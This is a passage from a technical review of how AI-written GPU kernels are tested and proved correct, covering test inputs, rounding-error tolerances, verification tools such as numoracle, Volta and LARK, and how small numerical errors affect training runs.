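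Sarkar then ran each kernel on 30 generated inputs in both fp32 and fp16, with sizes that included awkward values such as 1, 3 and 7. The reference ran in fp64, and each operation and format had its own absolute tolerance. This test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar later added a correct and a faulty version of flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention. On each of five GPU models, the test caught all 10 faulty kernels and passed all 16 correct ones.

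One of the Softmax bugs resembles the KernelBenchX fault described earlier. The kernel fills the unused places in a block with 0 instead of −∞, so each unused place adds 1 to the sum of exponentials. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it returns weights of 1/4 instead of 1/3. The kernel failed 6 of 10 runs with awkward sizes and none of the 10 runs with regular sizes.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarkar wrote the bugs, so the result doesn't measure how often models make these mistakes or what else they get wrong. Many of the bugs are also large. For example, omitting the factor of 0.5 from a kernel for GELU, another activation function, doubles every output. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reran the extended set with eleven testing strategies, including one that used five random inputs and a fixed tolerance of 0.01. Every strategy caught all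 ten bugs, so the set can't show which strategy is best.

*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) shows the differences between the methods more clearly because it counts individual runs. Each of the 26 kernels ran on eight inputs per strategy.

| Inputs | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes only | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small, awkward sizes only | 78% | 0% |
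| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Extreme values, including NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |

The last two rows are hard to interpret because the checker treated any NaN in the output as a failure, even where the reference also returned NaN. This caused the false alarms and probably inflated the detection rates. The first three rows are more useful. They show that testing awkward sizes caught more bugs without adding false alarms.

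Extreme inputs can also cause false alarms even when the checker works properly. Du and colleagues summed 4,096 terms of mixed sign and found that a correct kernel's error exceeded KernelBench's tolerance once they scaled the inputs up by a factor of more than about 300. The large terms cancel, but their rounding errors remain. They also reconstructed Sarkar's method from the paper, and their version rejected correct kernels 107 times.

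In one study, test inputs were chosen to expose as many mutants (kernels with deliberately inserted faults) as possible, from among inputs on which a known correct kernel passes. Two chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the 7,384 detectable mutants, while the five official random inputs caught 83.1%. When the inputs were chosen using half of the mutants and scored on the other half, two inputs still caught 94.8%. The best pair usually combined an ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness. The random input is worth keeping because 90 mutants failed only on that input.

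Li and colleagues tested 838 AI-written CUDA kernels from three public collections, and 548 passed a test with five random inputs. Using 32 random inputs instead of five raised the number of faulty kernels found only from 177 to 179. But 136 of the 548 kernels that had passed failed when given a wider range of fp32 inputs, including very large, very small and mostly zero values.

Some of those 136 failures are differences in behaviour rather than wrong arithmetic. For example, one program overwrote the negative numbers in its input, which the reference does not do. Another 362 kernels failed only in fp16 or bf16, and 359 of these could not run in those formats, so their failure was not silent.

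### Tolerances fitted to correct kernels

Better inputs don't help if the tolerance is loose enough to accept the resulting error. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes setting the tolerance from measured errors instead of guessing it. For each operation and format, Sarkar recorded the largest error from every passing run of a correct kernel, then set the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For fp16 attention, this cut the absolute tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023.

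The new tolerances raised the detection rate across 2,467 runs of faulty kernels from 73.2% to 82.4%. For the Softmax kernel with the wrong fill value, the rate in fp16 rose from 28% to 66%. False alarms also rose, from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels.

Fitting a tolerance requires a kernel already known to be correct, and the result is reliable only if future inputs resemble those used for the fit. Shi tested the second condition by fitting tolerances to ordinary random inputs and then running correct kernels on a wider range. With PyTorch as the reference, the fitted tolerances flagged between 31% and 41% of those correct runs, depending on the library. On rows with almost no variation or with values very close to zero, where normalisation magnifies rounding errors, they flagged at least 90%.

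*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures a new tolerance for each input instead of using a fixed one. The researchers run the reference twice, once in its normal format and once in fp64, and the gap between the two results shows how sensitive that input is to rounding. The tolerance is four times the 99th percentile of this gap. If the relative tolerance would exceed 0.001, the test is inconclusive. The factor of four is a judgement, though, and a correct kernel that adds in a less favourable order than the reference could still exceed the tolerance.

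### How large a legitimate error can be

We can also derive the size of legitimate errors mathematically, without any past runs. The worst-case bound for a sum of n products, nu/(1 − nu) · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, follows from counting the roundings. Each rounding multiplies the result by 1 + ε, where |ε| is at most the rounding unit u. Products added early go through the most roundings, so they are multiplied by up to n such factors. Even if every rounding pushes in the same direction, those factors together differ from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu), provided nu < 1.

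The smaller bound, which grows with √n, assumes that each rounding error has an average of zero, whatever the earlier errors were. Variances then add, so n errors of size at most u have a combined variance of at most nu² and a typical size of √n·u. Multiplying by a safety factor λ gives a limit on the gap between the computed sum ŝ and the exact sum s that fails only with a chosen small probability:

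|ŝ − s| ≤ λ√n·u · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, approximately.

In *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, Ipsen and Zhou (2019) derive an error bound with a factor of at most 8.7 for a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶. This bound is tighter than the worst-case bound once the vector length n exceeds 80.

For a sum of 4,096 products, the choice of accumulator makes an enormous difference:

| Accumulator | √n·u | Worst case, nu/(1 − nu) |
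|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.000004 | 0.00024 |
| fp16 | 0.03 | no bound, because nu = 2 |
| bf16 | 0.25 | no bound, because nu = 16 |

With the factor of 8.7, a kernel that keeps its total in fp32 should have an error within about 0.00003 of Σ|xᵢyᵢ|. Storing the result in fp16 can add another error of 0.0005 times the result's size. A kernel that accumulates in fp16 instead will usually exceed both by a wide margin, but would often still pass KernelBench's tolerance.

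When summing 4,096 ones, an fp32 accumulator returns 4,096, but an fp16 accumulator that adds them one at a time stops at 2,048. Neighbouring fp16 values are 2 apart there, so adding 1 rounds back to 2,048. The error is half of the correct answer, far more than the probabilistic limit of 0.03, because the rounding errors all have the same sign. That limit can't be trusted on inputs with this much structure.

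In one of their twelve checks, Shah and Shrestha allow a kernel that adds N numbers in a different order to differ from the reference by about 4ε√N times the scale of the data, where ε is the precision of the format. Unlike a fitted tolerance, this limit works for an operation that nobody has tested before. But it covers only a single sum, and most kernels do further calculations with the result.

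### Carrying the limit through a whole kernel

RMSNorm squares each number in a row, averages the squares, takes the square root of that average, divides each number by the root and multiplies the result by a weight. Each step can enlarge or shrink the errors from earlier steps. Shi's tool, numoracle, tracks these errors from the inputs to the output.

The tester first writes a short reference program and its precision plan, which states the format of every rounding. For the RMSNorm kernel in the Liger library, the plan keeps the row statistics in fp32 and stores both the normalised row and the output in bf16. The tool runs this program in fp64 on the same input as the kernel. Beside every value v, it keeps a limit D on errors that might all push in the same direction, and a list of random errors. It updates them as follows:

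1. **Rounding.** Each rounding in the plan adds a random error of at most about u(|v| + E), where E is the limit on the error so far.
2. **Arithmetic.** Adding two values adds their errors. Multiplying two values scales the error of each by the size of the other.
3. **Functions.** A function f, such as a root or an exponential, multiplies the error by its slope, |f′(v)|. The tool also increases D to allow for the curvature of f and the inaccuracy of the chip's version of it.
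4. **Combining.** Errors from separate roundings partly cancel, so the tool adds their squares and takes the root. Errors that come from the same rounding add up in full.

The last rule requires a record of where each error came from. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3/512 to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by the rounded number, and adds the results. The rounding changes the number by 1/512, and that same error enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. A method that treated these as 4,096 separate errors would allow a total error of only 1.42 and reject a correct kernel. Because numoracle records that they share an origin, it allows 17.1.

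At the end, each output has the limit

B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ)).

Here W is the worst-case total of the random errors, R is their combined typical size, N is the number of outputs and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm across the whole call. Shi sets δ to one in a million, which makes λ about 7.7 for a million outputs. The first check requires every output to lie within B of the fp64 value.

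A second check tests the final rounding. It rounds both ends of the range of possible values before storage and accepts only results within the rounded range. Suppose the value before storage is 1.99. Its bf16 neighbours are about 1.984 and 1.992, so a correct kernel stores 1.992, while one that cuts off the extra digits stores 1.984. The first check accepts 1.984 because it is only 0.006 from the true value, and the check allows about 0.008. The second check rejects it because both ends of the range here round to 1.992.

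### What numoracle caught and missed

Shi evaluated numoracle on 13 Triton operations from Liger, Unsloth (another library of training kernels) and vLLM. Small edits to the operations' source code, such as an extra rounding or a mask shifted by one place, produced 124 mutants that changed the output. A detection counted only if the test rejected the mutant and passed the correct kernel on the same input. Numoracle detected 116 mutants, while four fixed tolerances, three of which are shown in the table, detected between 59 and 83.

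| Test | Mutants caught | Correct Liger runs flagged | Correct Unsloth runs flagged | Correct vLLM runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tolerance from AMD's proposed formula | 83 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 76 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| PyTorch defaults | 59 | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% |

On each of two GPU models, the tool raised no false alarms in 3,960 runs of the original kernels and 30,000 runs of variants with harmless changes, such as a different block size.

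Tuning a fixed tolerance narrows the gap with numoracle only on familiar inputs. Shi tried 400 ways of setting one for the Liger kernels. The best one that kept false alarms to 1% in every group of inputs caught 31 of 53 mutants, while numoracle caught 50. A tolerance chosen with full knowledge of the mutants caught 52, but it flagged 70% of correct runs on the rows where normalisation magnifies rounding errors.

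The guarantee of few false alarms depends on several assumptions:

- Rounding errors must average to zero. An alternative mode drops this assumption and uses worst-case limits throughout, but it misses some faults that the normal mode finds.
- The chip's functions and matrix units must be as accurate as the tool assumes. A calibration of less than a minute tests this for each GPU and compiler version. It showed that the matrix units on both GPUs cut digits off instead of rounding, which biases totals towards zero.
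- No intermediate value may overflow, and no divisor may come too close to zero. If the tool can't rule these out, it reports the result as inconclusive. That happened in 634 of about 17,000 runs on unusual inputs.
- The tool's own fp64 arithmetic must be accurate enough, which Shi checked on samples with 100-digit arithmetic.

Of the eight mutants the method missed, three misplaced the small constant that stops a normalisation from dividing by zero. This changes the output by about one part in a million on ordinary rows, but the change is large on rows close to zero, and numoracle caught every case there. Another mutant added a rounding step to a loss, and the result stayed within the limit. One made the kernel more accurate, so there was no loss of accuracy to find. The last three left the largest error unchanged, although two pushed results towards zero in at least 95% of runs. Pooling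 many runs might expose such a bias, but some correct kernels are also consistently biased. Someone could also deliberately plant an error small enough to stay within any limit that allows for rounding.

Mutants may not resemble real mistakes, so Shi also replayed past bugs from the same libraries. The tool detected six of seven bugs from Liger and Unsloth and never rejected a repaired version. The fix for the seventh made a kernel match another library's rounding and didn't correct a demonstrated loss of accuracy. The counts below include inputs on which a bug has no visible effect.

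| Fault in the old version | Inputs on which numoracle found it | Inputs on which the project's test found it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss: gradient stored too early in low precision | 49 of 80 | 20 of 40 |
| Output layer combined with a loss: intermediate result kept in low precision | 128 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| LayerNorm: row statistics saved in low precision | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| RMSNorm: conversions to fp32 in the wrong places | 149 of 160 | 0 of 80 |
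| Cross-entropy loss: padding mask not restored | 120 of 120 | not replayed |
| RMSNorm backward pass: wrong when gradients have gaps between them in memory | 440 of 560 | not replayed |

Developers fixed five of these six in August and September 2026, so such faults were present in widely used training libraries until very recently.

The replay also included the vLLM memory bug that a test with tolerances of 0.5 had missed. The tool caught it in all 120 runs, but the old tolerance also caught it in 75 of 80 when Shi applied it to the replay's inputs. The old test's narrow coverage therefore probably mattered at least as much as its tolerance. The tool also found the second fault on the same path in 83 of 90 runs and passed the corrected kernel every time.

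### Checking gradients

Testing a kernel's forward outputs does not check its backward pass, so Shi writes the backward pass as a separate reference with its own precision plan. A fixed tolerance works especially badly for the backward pass. For RMSNorm's backward pass in bf16, correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125, twenty times as much, on the most difficult rows.

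The check on gradients in Shah and Shrestha's verifier uses finite differences, which need no formula for the backward pass. In one common form, the tester moves the input x a small distance h in a random direction d and observes how the loss L changes:

[L(x + hd) − L(x − hd)] / 2h ≈ ∇L(x) · d.

A directional-derivative test compares two estimates of how fast L changes along a chosen direction. One comes from finite differences of the forward pass, and the other from the backward kernel's gradient ∇L(x). If they differ by more than the finite-difference approximation allows, the forward and backward passes are inconsistent. One direction tests the whole gradient at once, but errors in different components can cancel, so it makes sense to try several directions.

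A large finite-difference step h adds an error of order h² because the loss is curved, while a small one magnifies rounding errors to order u/h, where u is the unit roundoff. The best compromise is a step near u^(1/3), which leaves an error of order u^(2/3). For a smooth function of ordinary size, this is roughly 0.0015% in fp32 but 2.5% in bf16, so the tester should calculate the differences with an fp64 version of the forward pass.

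That version should also be independent of the kernel. If a model writes the wrong formula for an activation function and then differentiates it correctly, the forward and backward passes will agree even though both are wrong.

### Relations that must hold between outputs

Metamorphic testing checks outputs against a rule for how they should change when inputs change, instead of against a known correct answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and notes that one rule can serve any number of generated tests. Each rule is a necessary condition for correctness, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so a violation proves a fault even when nobody knows the correct output.

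Sarkar notes that tests of AI-written kernels rarely use these rules. None of the studies above measured how many faults the rules catch, but for some of the faults already described, simple algebra shows whether the rules would catch them.

Softmax weights must add up to 1 in each row, so a test can check the row sums. The kernel that returns all zeros passes KernelBench's tolerance, but its rows add up to 0. The kernel that normalised each chunk separately produced rows that added up to 384. A second test can add the same constant to every input in a row, which must leave the weights unchanged. If the constant is 100, a kernel that doesn't subtract the largest input before taking exponentials will overflow, because exp(100) is about 10⁴³ and the largest fp32 number is about 3 × 10³⁸.

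GELU and SiLU, two common activation functions, both satisfy f(x) − f(−x) = x. Sarkar's faulty GELU kernel omits the factor of 0.5, so it gives 2x and fails this test. The faulty SiLU kernel uses sigmoid(2x) instead of sigmoid(x) but still satisfies the rule exactly. Similarly, an attention kernel without the 1/√D factor still passes a check that its weights add up to 1. Because a faulty kernel can satisfy a single rule, a useful test needs several rules together with a reference.

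Most rules also need an allowance for rounding, which a calculated limit can supply, but a few are exact. For example, doubling every number in one input of a matrix multiplication changes only exponents, so a kernel that adds in the same order must return exactly doubled outputs, unless a value becomes too large or too small for the format.

### What the checks cost

The times below come from different GPUs and workloads, so they give only a rough sense of scale. Li and colleagues' times include running each kernel until it first fails.

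| Method | What the tester supplies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five random inputs | A reference | About 1.5 minutes per kernel |
| Wider values and formats | A reference | About 4.7 minutes per kernel, or 3.5 if the source code guides the choice of tests |
| Fitted tolerances | Earlier runs of a correct kernel | Seconds, once those runs exist |
| numoracle | A reference and precision plan, usually 10 to 29 lines for Liger | About 0.02 seconds per call |
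| Finite differences | An fp64 forward pass | Two forward passes per direction |
| Relations | One rule per property | One sum or one extra run per rule |

The output checks in numoracle take a median of 83 times as long as the kernel, not counting the time to build the reference. This is fast enough for a test suite, since the experiments on each library took between 6.5 and 17 minutes on the faster GPU, but far too slow to run at every training step.

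Writing the precision plan also takes judgement, because a plan that is too permissive misses faults and one that is too strict rejects correct kernels. The second problem occurred during development, when a plan described a bf16 product as fp32. Shi used Claude and Codex to help write the references, which saves time, but a model that wrote both the kernel and the reference could make the same mistake in both.

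## Can a kernel be proved correct?

A test shows that a kernel gave acceptable outputs on the inputs someone tried. A proof covers every input that meets stated conditions, including inputs that nobody would think to try. In simplified form, the theorem to prove is:

for every permitted input x, and every starting state of the chip's memory that holds x, the kernel finishes and its output equals S(x).

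Here S is the specification, a mathematical definition of what the kernel should compute. A program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof, so a language model can write it without anyone having to trust the model.

A proof that a kernel is correct may assume that the input and output occupy separate memory, or that the program launches exactly 256 threads per block. If the training program violates such an assumption, the proof no longer applies.

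### Safety is not correctness

A complete proof establishes three properties. Memory safety means that every read and write stays inside the memory set aside for the kernel. Freedom from races means that whenever two threads use the same location and at least one writes to it, a barrier fixes the order. Equality with the specification means that the outputs are right. This third property is needed because a kernel that fills its output with zeros can have the first two and still be wrong.

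Races are especially hard to find by testing. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines. Its threads copy a slab of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the slabs and move on to the next pair. Without one of its barriers, a thread can overwrite a slab that another thread is still reading. On a given GPU the reads may always finish first, so the kernel passes every test, but NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that order.

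### Running two kernels on symbols

Volta, a tool that first appeared in November 2025, checks whether an optimised kernel computes the same function as a simple one. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, describe how it replaces the input numbers with symbols and runs both kernels on them, so that each output is a formula. It works on PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its GPUs, in three steps:

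1. Run one thread until it reaches a barrier, then the next, and record every memory location that each one reads or writes.
2. Report a race if two threads' accesses conflict with no barrier between them, and a deadlock if every thread is waiting and no barrier can open.
3. For each output, subtract one kernel's formula from the other's and check that the difference is zero for all real inputs.

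The researchers used the proof assistant Agda to prove that every order of threads leads to the same formulas if there is no race or deadlock, so trying one order is enough.

Softmax over two numbers shows how the third step works. The plain formula for the first output is exp(x₁) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂)). The version in FlashAttention first subtracts the larger input, M, which gives exp(x₁ − M) / (exp(x₁ − M) + exp(x₂ − M)). The two are equal if this cross-multiplied difference is zero:

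exp(x₁ − M)·(exp(x₁) + exp(x₂)) − exp(x₁)·(exp(x₁ − M) + exp(x₂ − M)).

Multiplying out gives exp(2x₁ − M) + exp(x₁ + x₂ − M), minus the same two terms, so the difference is zero. Driscoll and colleagues proved a theorem about sums of terms p(x)·exp(h(x)), where each p and h is a polynomial. If no two exponents differ by only a constant, the sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. Volta can therefore collect the terms with matching exponents and check whether their coefficients sum to zero. It handles maxima such as M by separate rules that the theorem doesn't cover.

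Volta proved three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code equal to their reference. It did the same for several attention kernels and for a convolution that language models had optimised over 13 rounds to 1.8 times PyTorch's speed. It rejected three of the seven kernels in a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial because they rely on groups of threads moving in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. While working on the convolution, the researchers also found that 64 threads could read from a 48-element array in shared memory without triggering an error on three generations of GPU. Volta reports such reads, but NVIDIA's checking tool can miss them.

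Volta requires all sizes in advance, and it can't handle kernels whose control flow depends on the data, such as those that select the largest few values. It also doesn't support square roots, which RMSNorm uses.

A more serious limit is that the researchers compared only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumed that the others behave alike. The convolution has 302,500 output positions per filter and processes them in tiles of 128, so the last tile contains only 36. A mistake in handling that tile might not show up in the first block. Ordinary tests often miss boundary faults of this kind, so the proof leaves out a case where a guarantee would be most useful.

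### Adding a proof to a kernel, or building it in

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to annotate a finished CUDA kernel so that a verifier called VerCors can check it. The annotations give each thread permissions for memory locations. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any fraction above 0 to read it. The permissions for one location can never add up to more than 1, so if one thread can write there, no other thread can read it. VerCors then has to prove that every thread holds the permissions it uses and stays within bounds.

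The researchers applied this to kernels that Claude 4 Sonnet had written for the 100 single-operation problems in KernelBench Level 1. They proved 74 kernels free of memory errors and races. In another 17 cases, the automatic solver behind VerCors was unstable, meaning trivial edits could change whether it found a proof. In the remaining 9, the agent didn't find suitable annotations. These 26 failures don't show that the kernels have bugs, and the researchers later completed one of the proofs by hand.

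The agent depended heavily on past proofs. It verified no kernels with reference material alone, 13 when it also had ten worked examples, and 74 with a guide that it updated after each success.

ProofWright proved equality with the specification for only 14 of the kernels. In each of these 14, every thread computes one output independently, as in an activation function. For three loss functions, it proved the element-by-element part but not the sum that follows. It could not prove equality for matrix multiplication or normalisation, which make up much of a training step, because they also combine many values into each output.

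Kuiper, the system that Martínez and Sorensen used in June 2026, builds the proof into the kernel. Agents write in a language where each function has a specification of what it requires and guarantees, and a translator turns the verified program into CUDA. The agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) first wrote a working kernel with placeholders for the missing proofs and tested it. They then added the specification and used the verifier's error messages to revise the proof. A human planned the work and reviewed the results.

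This produced verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 problems, largely because the agents could reuse proofs. Once they had proved a general component, such as a sum over an array, they could use it in many kernels. Four of the loss functions, for instance, use the same three stages and differ mainly in the calculation for each element. With these components already proved, a new kernel took about 60 to 150 lines.

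LARK, which appeared in November 2026, proves that existing low-level kernels are equal to their PyTorch versions. Its designers defined each supported GPU instruction once in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A fixed translator turns the kernel into Lean. Language models then divide the translated kernel into loops and segments and write the proof. Lean checks both the division and the proof.

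On a benchmark of 12 single operations, the open model GLM 5.3 proved 10 kernels correct in PTX, 10 in AMD's language HIP and 9 in CUDA. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several operations correct, including FlashAttention. In a separate test, LARK rejected all 42 mutants.

LARK verified nine of ten kernels adapted from production code in vLLM and other libraries. But nine of the ten had been changed in ways that could affect their meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, and the theorem applies to the changed version. The kernel LARK did not verify, a Softmax kernel, reads a value that another thread may be writing. This race is harmless because the kernel then discards the value, but LARK rejects any kernel with a race.

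LARK also doesn't prove full memory safety. Its mathematical model has unbounded memory, so a kernel could satisfy the theorem and still write outside the space the real program reserved.

### Exact numbers and stored numbers

Volta and LARK treat numbers as exact reals, ProofWright treats them as reals or integers, and Kuiper uses reals for most of its specifications. A kernel can then be proved correct even if it adds numbers in a different order, which fast kernels need to do. However, a kernel that overflows or loses precision can also be proved correct.

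Suppose both inputs to the two-number Softmax are 100, so each output should be 0.5. The version that subtracts the maximum computes exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(0)), which is 0.5. The plain version overflows in fp32, divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, so a developer could use a real-number proof to justify replacing the first version with the second. That replacement can't be proved correct in floating-point arithmetic, because the outputs differ on a permitted input.

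A kernel can also lose precision without an overflow. Volta treats a conversion between number formats as if it changed nothing, so it derives the same formula for a kernel that rounds its running total to fp16 after every addition as for one that keeps the total in fp32. But the fp16 total can stop growing partway through a long sum.

Kuiper's usual specification requires an output to approximate the correct real number but sets no limit on the error. Both the textbook matrix multiplication that failed KernelBench's test and the Kahan version that came much closer to PyTorch satisfy it. Only simple operations, such as ReLU and taking a maximum, have specifications that require exact floating-point results. The paper's text gives their number as 14, but its table marks 22.

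Precision faults were the kind that KernelBench's official test missed most often, and a proof over the reals can't detect them at all.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) instead prove that a kernel's fp32 outputs equal those of the specification. Fixed translators turn both the PyTorch program and the CUDA kernel into Lean, and VerCors separately checks memory safety and races. Each model had up to five valid attempts at 30 KernelBench problems.

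| Model | Equality proved | Safety proved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The system rejected several kernels for differences that a real-number proof would ignore. One ReLU kernel returned −0 where the specification returns +0, which rarely matters. A Softmax kernel computed the maximum with a CUDA function that discards NaN, while the specification passes NaN on. GPT-5.6 Terra made that mistake in all five attempts. It also used a faster, less accurate exponential in another activation function, then corrected it in the next round.

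The proofs leave the exponential function undefined. They show that the kernel and the specification apply the same function to the same number, so the result holds only if both call the same exponential routine.

Exact equality also excludes many good kernels. For matrix multiplication, the specification fixes the order of addition, so a kernel that splits the sum into blocks would fail even if it were more accurate. PyTorch's own GPU routines don't add from left to right either, so a kernel with a completed proof can still differ from PyTorch in the last digits. The work covers only fp32, while much training uses bf16, which LARK doesn't support either.

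A more useful theorem would bound the output's distance from the exact answer for every permitted input. None of these five systems proves such a theorem. Driscoll and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds are too large to be informative once a kernel reorders its additions.

That seems too pessimistic for a single long sum. With 4,096 products, the worst-case error limit for an fp32 total is more than a hundred times smaller than the typical error scale for an fp16 total, so even a worst-case proof would rule out the fp16 kernel. Until such proofs exist, a developer can use a real-number proof to check the formula and indexing, and test the precision against a calculated limit on rounding error.

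### Time and speed

The systems report cost in different units and ran on different problems, so the figures don't rank them.

| System | Reported cost of checking | Effect on the kernel's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | 42 to 53 seconds for each Claude Code matrix multiplication, about 160 seconds for FlashAttention | None, because it checks finished kernels |
| ProofWright | About 3 minutes per kernel | None reported |
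| Kuiper | No times reported | Kernels not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA |
| Lean and VerCors | 9 hours for 30 problems with Opus 5, 14 hours with GPT-5.6 Terra | Speed was not a goal, and the fixed order of addition rules out common optimisations |
| LARK | About 107 million input tokens per combined operation with Opus 5.5 | None for kernels it accepts unchanged, but it doesn't support some newer GPU features |

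Volta is quick enough to check a promising kernel at the end of an automated search. The Lean and VerCors runs averaged about 18 minutes per problem with Opus 5, including the time to write and revise the kernels. That is acceptable for a kernel that will run for months, but slow if repeated for every candidate in a search that tries thousands.

Kuiper's kernels could be faster and still be proved correct. Its translator adds no checks that run on the GPU, and Martínez and Sorensen attribute the kernels' slowness to optimisations that the agents haven't yet made. They suggest combining kernels and improving memory access as next steps.

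### What a proof leaves trusted

A valid proof can still establish the wrong thing. In an example printed by Chatterjee and colleagues, ReLU should be (x + |x|)/2, but both the kernel and its annotation omit the brackets and compute x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x is 2. Because the kernel and annotation agree, a verifier would find no error. The earlier mathematical definition has the brackets. A language model translated such definitions into annotations, and the researchers checked the translations by hand. The brackets may be missing only from the printed listing, but if the translation did contain a mistake, the proof would not show that the kernel is correct.

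A correct specification can also allow behaviour that a caller doesn't expect. Kuiper's verified kernel for mean squared error overwrites its array of predictions as part of its specification. A training program that needs those predictions again must copy them first.

Models are becoming good at writing specifications. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming in Lean. 81.3% passed a stricter automatic comparison, counting only problems where the benchmark's own specification was correct. Human review remains important, but a short specification is much easier to review than an optimised kernel, and many kernels can share it.

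A proof also relies on the mathematical description matching the real kernel. Browne and colleagues prove equality for a translated version of the kernel that runs its threads one after another, so an error in their translator could invalidate the result. Zhang, Nie and colleagues use an AI-written Lean version of each PyTorch operation, which they test but don't prove correct.

The checking software can also contain bugs. Browne and colleagues rely on both Lean and an automatic solver being correct. Volta's researchers machine-checked their main lemma about thread order, but not the program that compares formulas. In Kuiper, a few technical lemmas about memory access still lack proofs. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that solvers, translators and proof checkers have all had serious bugs. They argue that many kernels share these tools, so fixing a bug in one benefits all those kernels,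 whereas every new kernel test can introduce its own mistakes.

These proofs assume that the compiler is correct. Kuiper's guarantee depends on the translation into CUDA and then on NVIDIA's compiler. Volta and the PTX version of LARK start closer to the hardware, but they still depend on NVIDIA's translation from PTX into machine code. Proofs about single kernels also don't cover the distributed program that calls those kernels and combines their results.

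Finally, the chip must carry out each instruction as the mathematical model describes. LARK's designers compared their instruction definitions with real GPUs on random inputs, which is again a test rather than a proof. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) presents a GPU design with a machine-checked proof. The proof covers only the design, so an individual chip can still have a manufacturing defect or fail with age.

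## What does a small numerical error do to a training run?

An error that gets past a kernel's tests can enter the gradients and, through them, the weights. Training tolerates some error because every gradient is already noisy: it is computed from a small sample of the data, and rounding adds more noise. The damage from a kernel error depends on its size and on whether the errors from different steps cancel.

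### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose each step of a million-step run has an error of 1/10,000 of a step. If the sign of each error is random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps: 0.0001 × √1,000,000 = 0.1 of a step. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 steps, a thousand times as much.

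Real errors often combine a random part of typical size s with a constant bias b. After T steps, the random parts add up to about s√T and the biases to bT, so the bias dominates once T exceeds (s/b)². If b is 1% of s, the two totals are about equal after 10,000 steps, and after a million steps the total from the bias is about ten times as large.

This model omits how later steps correct earlier ones. When an error moves a weight away from a value that suits the data, the next gradients tend to push it back. If each step removed 1% of the displacement, the biased error would level off at 0.01 of a step instead of reaching 100, and the random error at about 0.0007. But the correction is weak in directions where the loss is almost flat, and it works only if the correcting gradients are right. The model also omits feedback, where an error changes the weights in a way that makes later errors larger.

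Stochastic rounding helps separate the effect of an error's bias from the effect of its size. Ordinary rounding can err in the same direction every time on similar data. Stochastic rounding picks the upper or lower neighbouring value at random, with probabilities that make the average exact, so it removes the bias but adds noise. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) tested it on language models that carry a running state through the text. Storing that state in bf16 with ordinary rounding made five models write longer answers. Stochastic rounding, still in bf16, brought answer length and accuracy back to fp32 levels in four of the five.

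Those models were answering questions, but *FLAMIA* (2026) reports a result from training with 4-bit attention. Stochastic rounding of one input to the gradient calculation lowered the validation loss from 0.943 to 0.921. The method helped only where ordinary rounding would have turned many small gradients into zero. Elsewhere, the noise it added made it a poor choice.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

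Faulty hardware provides direct evidence, because engineers can run the same job on a good machine and a bad one. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators) that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests because of silent data corruption, and 15 that had passed. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation and confirmed that all the healthy nodes returned identical results, so any difference on a faulty node was a hardware error.

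The researchers first tested submodules individually. They compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block in a 16-layer model on a faulty node and a healthy one, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy node's so that errors couldn't accumulate. Errors appeared on 12 of the 15 nodes. On ten of those 12, fewer than 2 values in 10,000 were wrong on average, while on the worst node 2.9% of forward attention values were wrong. The errors often came in bursts, and on four nodes the average relative error among the wrong values peaked above a factor of 100.

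Next, they let errors build up over one complete optimiser step at a time in a 32-layer model similar to Llama 3 8B, resetting the weights after each step. They measured the length of the error in the gradient relative to the length of the true gradient, ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖. Huge errors in a few values made only a small difference to the gradient as a whole. The relative error reached at most 5.1% on any node at any step, and 12 of the 15 nodes never exceeded 2%.

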